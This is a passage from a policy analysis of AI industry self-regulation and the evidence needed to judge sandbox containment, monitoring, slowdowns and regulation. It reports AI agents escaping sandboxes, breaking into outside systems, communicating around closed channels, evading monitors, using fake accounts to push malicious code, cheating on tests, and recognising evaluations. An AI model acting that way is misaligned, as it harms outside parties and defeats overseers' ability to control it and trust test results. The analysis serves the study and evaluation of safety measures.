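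OpenAI presents its programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily. If he is right about the change of emphasis, a weaker promise shared by six companies has become an acceptable substitute for a stronger one made by two.

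### Earlier promises by AI companies

The accord follows an earlier set of AI promises made at the White House. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies against a detailed list of what each commitment should involve, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

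A low score could mean that a company kept its promise without saying so, especially on security, where it has reason to keep details private, so the study is better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises. A high score isn't very reassuring, since OpenAI came first with 83% and its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year, during the kind of testing that the commitments encouraged.

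At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that defined which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, METR counted 12 of the eventual 20 signatories that had published a framework.

Some voluntary safety commitments failed when they became hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told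 Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Kaplan's explanation is almost exactly what the two-lab game predicts. Changing a promise openly is more honest than quietly ignoring it, and the old rule may have been a poor one. But such a promise was supposed to hold when a lab came under pressure. Amodei's current promise, to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, would be much harder to trigger.

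### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. For years, the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties.

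King and Lenox studied how Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, affected pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that US plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for size and type of business, they found that members did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and they found some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, which suggests that some of them joined to improve their reputation.

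Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimating that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly 70%.

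A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and shuts its plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, companies will do well at stopping agents from deleting company or customer data, but worse at protecting strangers from an agent that escapes a test.

The nuclear industry's record is much better. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year. Its teams inspect and rate every plant about once every two years. INPO shares the ratings privately with the operators' chief executives, who can see which of them is letting the others down. The industry's mutual insurer uses the ratings when setting premiums.

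James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by the time he spoke. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident and operators gained experience.

Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how much the institute relied on the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO knew the plant better than the NRC did, but its criticism had far more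 effect after the NRC shut the plant down.

### How AI compares

| Condition | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None required | Every plant, about every two years | Under way at two labs; auditors due at six companies |
| Cost of a bad result | No explicit penalty | Higher premiums, pressure from peers | Bad publicity, possible lawsuits |
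| Regulator able to stop the activity | Partly, though much of the pollution was legal | Yes | No dedicated regulator for containment |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

Inspections of AI labs are improving quickly, and embedded evaluators may eventually know a lab as well as INPO knows a reactor. The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. In INPO's early decades, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they could share their best safety methods without losing customers. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help a competitor.

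INPO had another advantage, which Rees's title refers to. Operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States, so each had a strong interest in the safety of the worst plant. AI labs share some of this interest, since the July attack brought calls for regulation of the whole industry. But customers can also leave a lab that has had an accident for one that hasn't, so a lab may gain business from a rival's failure. A much larger incident might change that, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities.

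AI companies could copy some of INPO's methods without a new law. They could share evaluators' ratings among their chief executives, and insurers could use the ratings to set premiums. Antitrust law would be less of an obstacle to these measures than to an agreed slowdown.

INPO also had every American nuclear operator as a member, whereas the accord has six signatories. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times, and both companies develop their own AI models. The Chinese labs that are only months behind the frontier have made no commitments under the accord.

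## What evidence would show a technical fix is adequate

Researchers could judge Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, because US plants had to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI agents. Nvidia says its platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach, and critics reply that a platform isn't enough, but neither claim can be tested until someone defines what an adequate fix must achieve.

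### Defining adequacy

A platform is adequate if it keeps a particular kind of failure, among particular agents, below a rate people have agreed to accept, and does so at least as well as the realistic alternatives. Whether a platform meets this standard can differ from one user to another.

| | A shop's complaints agent | A lab's hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One, on a commercial model with its safeguards on | Thousands at a time, on an unreleased model with its safeguards off |
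| Failure to prevent | Changing or leaking customer records | Reaching any outside system |
| Runs a year | 50 | 1 million |
| Failures people will accept | One in ten years | One in ten years |
| Highest acceptable rate | 1 in 500 runs | 1 in 10 million runs |
| Alternative | An employee reads the complaints | The lab's own sandbox, or no test |

Both users will accept one failure a decade, but the lab runs so many more agents that its containment must be 20,000 times as reliable. The lab should arguably accept an even lower failure rate, since strangers would bear the harm.

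Vendors can easily leave out a comparison with what the customer would otherwise use. Almost any sandbox looks good compared with no containment, but a lab already has a sandbox, so Nvidia would have to show that its platform lets fewer agents out than the lab's own. The shop has an easier comparison, with employees who also leak customer lists and delete the wrong record.

Whether a fix is adequate depends just as much on which failure it is meant to prevent. A platform could adequately keep an agent away from outside systems but do nothing to stop it from making up half of a summary.

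### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries justify such claims with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and operators are supposed to keep each one up to date for as long as the system exists.

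*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the lab in the table, a case for Nvidia's platform might look like this:

- Objective: no more than one escape in 10 million runs.
- Scope: hacking tests on one version of OpenShell, on servers with Sentry, where agents may contact only the AI model.
- Argument: the policy gives an agent no other way out, and if an agent breaks the sandbox anyway, Sentry cuts it off.
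- Evidence: a proof about the policy, attacks on the sandbox, and attacks on Sentry by testers who begin with full control of the server.

Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. Sentry matters only after OpenShell has failed, so a demonstration in which OpenShell stops every agent provides no evidence about Sentry.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the traditional way of building a safety case depends on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which agents mostly lack. The method suits a sandbox better than a model, because engineers can list the ways in and out of a sandbox. But Nvidia changes OpenShell often, and a new model may attack it in ways nobody has tried. A safety case for OpenShell should therefore lapse whenever OpenShell or the model changes, until somebody checks it again.

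Anthropic already updates its argument about misalignment risk in this way. It presents the argument as numbered claims and explains with each new model which claims have changed. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes the format but worries that Anthropic will dismiss one small change after another and keep the argument after it stops being credible. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic accepted that greater capability had weakened some of the claims but kept its conclusion. He also asks what results on the company's biology and hacking tests would have changed its mind. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview did include a section on observations that could change the company's assessment. A safety case for a security platform needs a similar section.

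A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry concluded that the safety case should have identified the danger, but the people preparing it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A vendor demonstration can show that a feature works, but it is the weakest evidence that a fix is adequate, because the seller chooses the task and decides whether to publish the result. Nvidia's experiment with agents that proposed changes to their own policies is an example.

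A replay tests a product or model on an incident that has already happened. Anthropic replayed a failed attack from AISI's testing in July, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Restarted from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

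Nvidia could invite someone to rebuild OpenAI's July test, including the flawed package service, and run the same models inside OpenShell. Without that test, Boitano's claim about the Hugging Face breach remains a prediction. Even a successful result would cover only a route that Nvidia already knew about.

Independent adversarial testing can find routes of attack the vendor has not thought of. In spring 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a competition, hosted by AISI, in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that more than 62,000 attacks succeeded and that every model failed at least once. On a selection of the attacks, one try worked 20% to 60% of the time, and ten tries almost always worked. A test that gives each attacker one try will make a product look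 much safer than it is.

The best evidence is the rate of incidents in real use, measured over a known number of runs. For example, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of completions in Mythos 5.1's monitored work inside the company included attempts to get around guardrails. At that rate, a million completions a day could still include almost 100 such cases.

The rate of break-ins depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic found four break-ins when it scanned about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. But the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million. Anthropic's original search found three break-ins in 141,006 hacking tests, or one in 47,000. The most useful figure would be the rate among tests that somebody had left online by mistake, because the other agents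 had no opportunity to break in.

A low incident count may also mean that incidents went undetected. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that the companies and AISI took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months, to detect the incidents disclosed by early August.

Models have far more of this evidence behind them than the products meant to contain them:

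| Evidence | For AI models | For OpenShell and Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | Common | One published experiment, on OpenShell's approval process |
| Replay of a past incident | Yes, by Anthropic and AISI | None published, as far as is known |
| Independent adversarial testing | Yes, by AISI, Gray Swan and others | None published, as far as is known |
| Incident rate in use | A few figures from developers | None published, as far as is known |

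### What a clean record proves

Suppose outsiders do test the platform and no agent escapes. Let p be the chance of an escape in each run, and assume that no run affects another. The chance that all n runs stay inside is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest escape rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So

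p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent completes 3,000 test runs without an escape, the 95% upper bound on its escape rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company running a million agents a day could have up to 1,000 escapes daily. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 runs can't show that.

The shop needs 1,500 clean runs to support its target of 1 in 500, and an automated test could complete them quickly. The lab needs 30 million, which would take thirty years of its own testing, so it can't establish its target by counting clean runs.

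Testing the two layers separately could provide this evidence. If OpenShell fails in at most 1 in 3,162 attacks, and Sentry fails in at most 1 in 3,162 of the cases where OpenShell has already failed, both will fail in at most about 1 in 10 million attacks. Supporting each figure takes about 9,500 attacks without a failure, or 19,000 in total. Confidence in the combined figure drops to around 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. This method works only if the Sentry tests start with everything an agent could have gained by defeating OpenShell, such as stolen credentials.

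The testers must also notice any escape. If they detect only a share d of escapes, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (d × n)

so 3,000 apparently clean runs with a monitor that misses half the escapes allow a rate of 1 in 500.

### Agents that learn from one another

When agents share what they learn, one run can affect another, so the runs can't be treated as independent. In July, one agent's discovery could reach about 1,200 others through OpenAI's improvised message board. Closing a channel doesn't reliably make the runs independent again. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that OpenAI's agents found another way to communicate after researchers closed the first.

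Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in groups. If each group has m members, the number of independent runs that n runs are worth is about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the results of a swarm's members match. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if either all the members escape or none do. If three swarms of 1,000 agents produce 3,000 clean runs and ρ is only 0.01, those runs are worth about 273 independent ones, and the upper bound on the escape rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If ρ is 1, the lab has effectively run three trials, and three swarms that each had a 63% chance of escaping would still all produce clean results 5% of the time.

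A record with no escapes can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between escapes by agents in the same swarm, so the safest approach is to count a whole swarm as one run.

In Nvidia's own experiment, no agent gained write access to the protected repository in 416 decisions, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such access at about 0.7% per decision. But the decisions came from twelve sessions. If what happened early in a session affected later decisions, the sessions should be counted instead, and the upper bound is about 22% per session.

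Agents that never communicate still run on the same version of OpenShell, often under the same policy. A faulty update could expose all of them on the same day, no matter how many clean runs the previous version had.

### What the current figures measure

An agent escapes only if it tries to leave and succeeds:

P(escape) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Most published figures are about the first factor, the model's conduct. A platform like Nvidia's changes mainly the second.

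Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos 5.2 included more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

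If the scenarios were independent, the margin of error on the 3.1% is about 0.8 percentage points. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could therefore easily be chance, but the fall from 39% is too large to be. None of these figures predicts how often a model would leave its sandbox during ordinary work, where most tasks can be solved honestly. They may be a better guide to tests like OpenAI's, in which many tasks had never been solved. At a rate of 3.1%, 310 of 10,000 agents would try to get out of such a test.

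AISI has some evidence on the second factor from a test in which it told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs even though AISI had switched off its safeguards, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI used its own sandboxes, so the result is not a failure rate for OpenShell, but it suggests that a monitor should not be the only protection behind a weak boundary.

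In early December Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, with rates of 50.9% and 62.8%.

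Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times, since one cheat in 25 runs would be a rate of 4%. Repeating the scenarios makes their measured rate more precise, but it doesn't show what a model would do in a new one. Gray Swan thinks the target should be very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat in a working day. If 1,000 agents each had ten chances a day, a rate of 0.8% would produce 80 dishonest actions.

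Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it is also releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia. The partnership hasn't obviously made Gray Swan lenient toward Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an open Nvidia model did worst in another Gray Swan test, where hidden instructions hijacked the model within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time.

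Different tests can rank models differently. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second-best at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI models in that comparison must have done worse than 39%, but OpenAI had the four best models in Gray Swan's. AISI ran five earlier models 475 times each on hacking tasks and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that AISI considers these figures minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

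A cheating rate is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. Buyers who want to know how often an agent will cheat on their own work have to measure it on that work.

### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering the possibility is different from being convinced of it, but the test still provides very little evidence of how the model behaves when the possibility doesn't occur to it. At that rate, a test with 1,800 runs would include only 72 in which the model did not raise the question. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 72, its misconduct rate in such runs could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three.

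A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would in real use. The obvious worry is that it will behave better, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

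The effect of models recognising tests is hard to separate from real improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did.

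Bad conduct in a test deserves more weight than good conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

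Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognize by making them more realistic. OpenAI has models continue from points in real conversations, with personal details removed, though a simulated tool can still reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured both how models behaved and how well they could tell a test from real use. Any published rate of misconduct should come with a measure of how well the model could tell the difference.

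An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence about a boundary much less, because testers can tell the agent it is in a test and ask it to get out by any means. A model could still hide its ability by holding back effort, which is a good reason to test with several models and with skilled people as well. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

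Evidence that a boundary holds goes out of date, because newer models can defeat defences that stopped their predecessors, as they did on AISI's hardest simulated network. Testers should therefore repeat their attacks with each new frontier model, preferably before the lab runs it inside the platform.

Counts of incidents during use have a related problem, because they depend on monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra can, without writing out its working, solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch a plan that the model never writes down. This means d in the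 formula for a clean record is falling, so the same number of apparently clean runs is weaker evidence each year.

Most public data on how well technical fixes work comes from AI developers' own evaluations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that outsiders with deeper access conduct an audit across developers.

### Testing a slowdown

Amodei and others who want a slowdown should also have to provide evidence that labs used the extra time to make models safer, and that the labs would not have done so as quickly otherwise.

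AISI's response to the July incident is a small example of a pause with a clear purpose. It stopped its riskiest hacking tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI had made the changes and could resume most testing, and anyone could compare this with what it had promised.

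Making the changes doesn't prove they work, though. AISI logged unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July. About 40 clean runs under similar conditions, with agents that couldn't communicate, would be reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen.

A lab that delays training could do the same on a larger scale. Before the delay, it would publish the safety measures it wants to improve and the results it needs before restarting. Outside evaluators would then use tests the training team had never seen, since a team can train a model to pass a familiar test without making it safer. Anthropic's count of 18,000 repaired security issues measures work done, and it would be more persuasive with evidence that attackers now find it harder to get in.

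It is harder to show what would have happened at full speed. Anthropic's figure fell from 39% with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2 in about five months, mostly before it delayed its next pretraining run. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that the company had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. That was already a partial slowdown, so the drop doesn't prove that alignment can improve without one. Outsiders can't tell how much the pause contributed, or how much of the improvement was test awareness.

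Monitoring would be a better test of Amodei's year or two of slowdown. If monitors caught a larger share of frontier models' misconduct even as the models became more capable, the time was probably well spent. If monitors kept getting worse at the present rate, the slowdown would have postponed the danger without reducing it, as Häggström expects.

### Testing a rule

A successful reporting law will probably raise the number of reported incidents at first, because labs will disclose incidents they would once have kept quiet. The number of agents is also growing quickly. A regulator therefore needs to measure incidents per run and to find incidents without relying on the labs, for example through reports from victims.

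Serious escapes are also too rare to settle the matter quickly. If there were eight in the year before a law and four in the year after, the law might still have done nothing, because twelve escapes spread at random over two years would leave four or fewer in the second year about 19% of the time. A law passed after an exceptionally bad year is especially likely to look effective, since the next year will probably be closer to normal anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their test environments since July, which could reduce incidents in 2027 without any new law.

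Inspections would provide an answer much sooner. Suppose inspectors visited 300 randomly chosen test environments before a containment rule took effect and found 30 with an open internet connection. If they visited another 300 a year later and found only six, chance could hardly explain the drop. Inspectors could also record how long each lab takes to notice a staged escape. Developers just below the law's computing threshold would serve as a comparison group, though there may be too few for a precise comparison.

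The observations below would be worth watching for over the next year or two.

| Response | Should raise confidence | Should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's platform | Outsiders attack OpenShell and Sentry separately with the strongest models, thousands of times, and fail | An agent escapes from a correctly configured installation |
| Nvidia's platform | Someone replays OpenAI's July test inside it, original flaws included, and no agent gets out | Many customers leave it logging violations, or loosen their policies until it blocks almost nothing |
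| Slowdown | A lab names its safety goals before a delay, and outside evaluators confirm that it met them | A lab resumes training on schedule with its goals unmet |
| Slowdown | Models become more capable while monitors catch a larger share of their misconduct | Labs that never slowed down improve their safety results just as fast |
| Binding regulation | Random inspections find fewer open test environments, and labs notice escapes within minutes | Labs report fewer incidents while victims and researchers discover as many as before |
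| Binding regulation | Labs covered by a rule improve more than similar developers outside it | Agents escape from a test environment that inspectors had recently approved |
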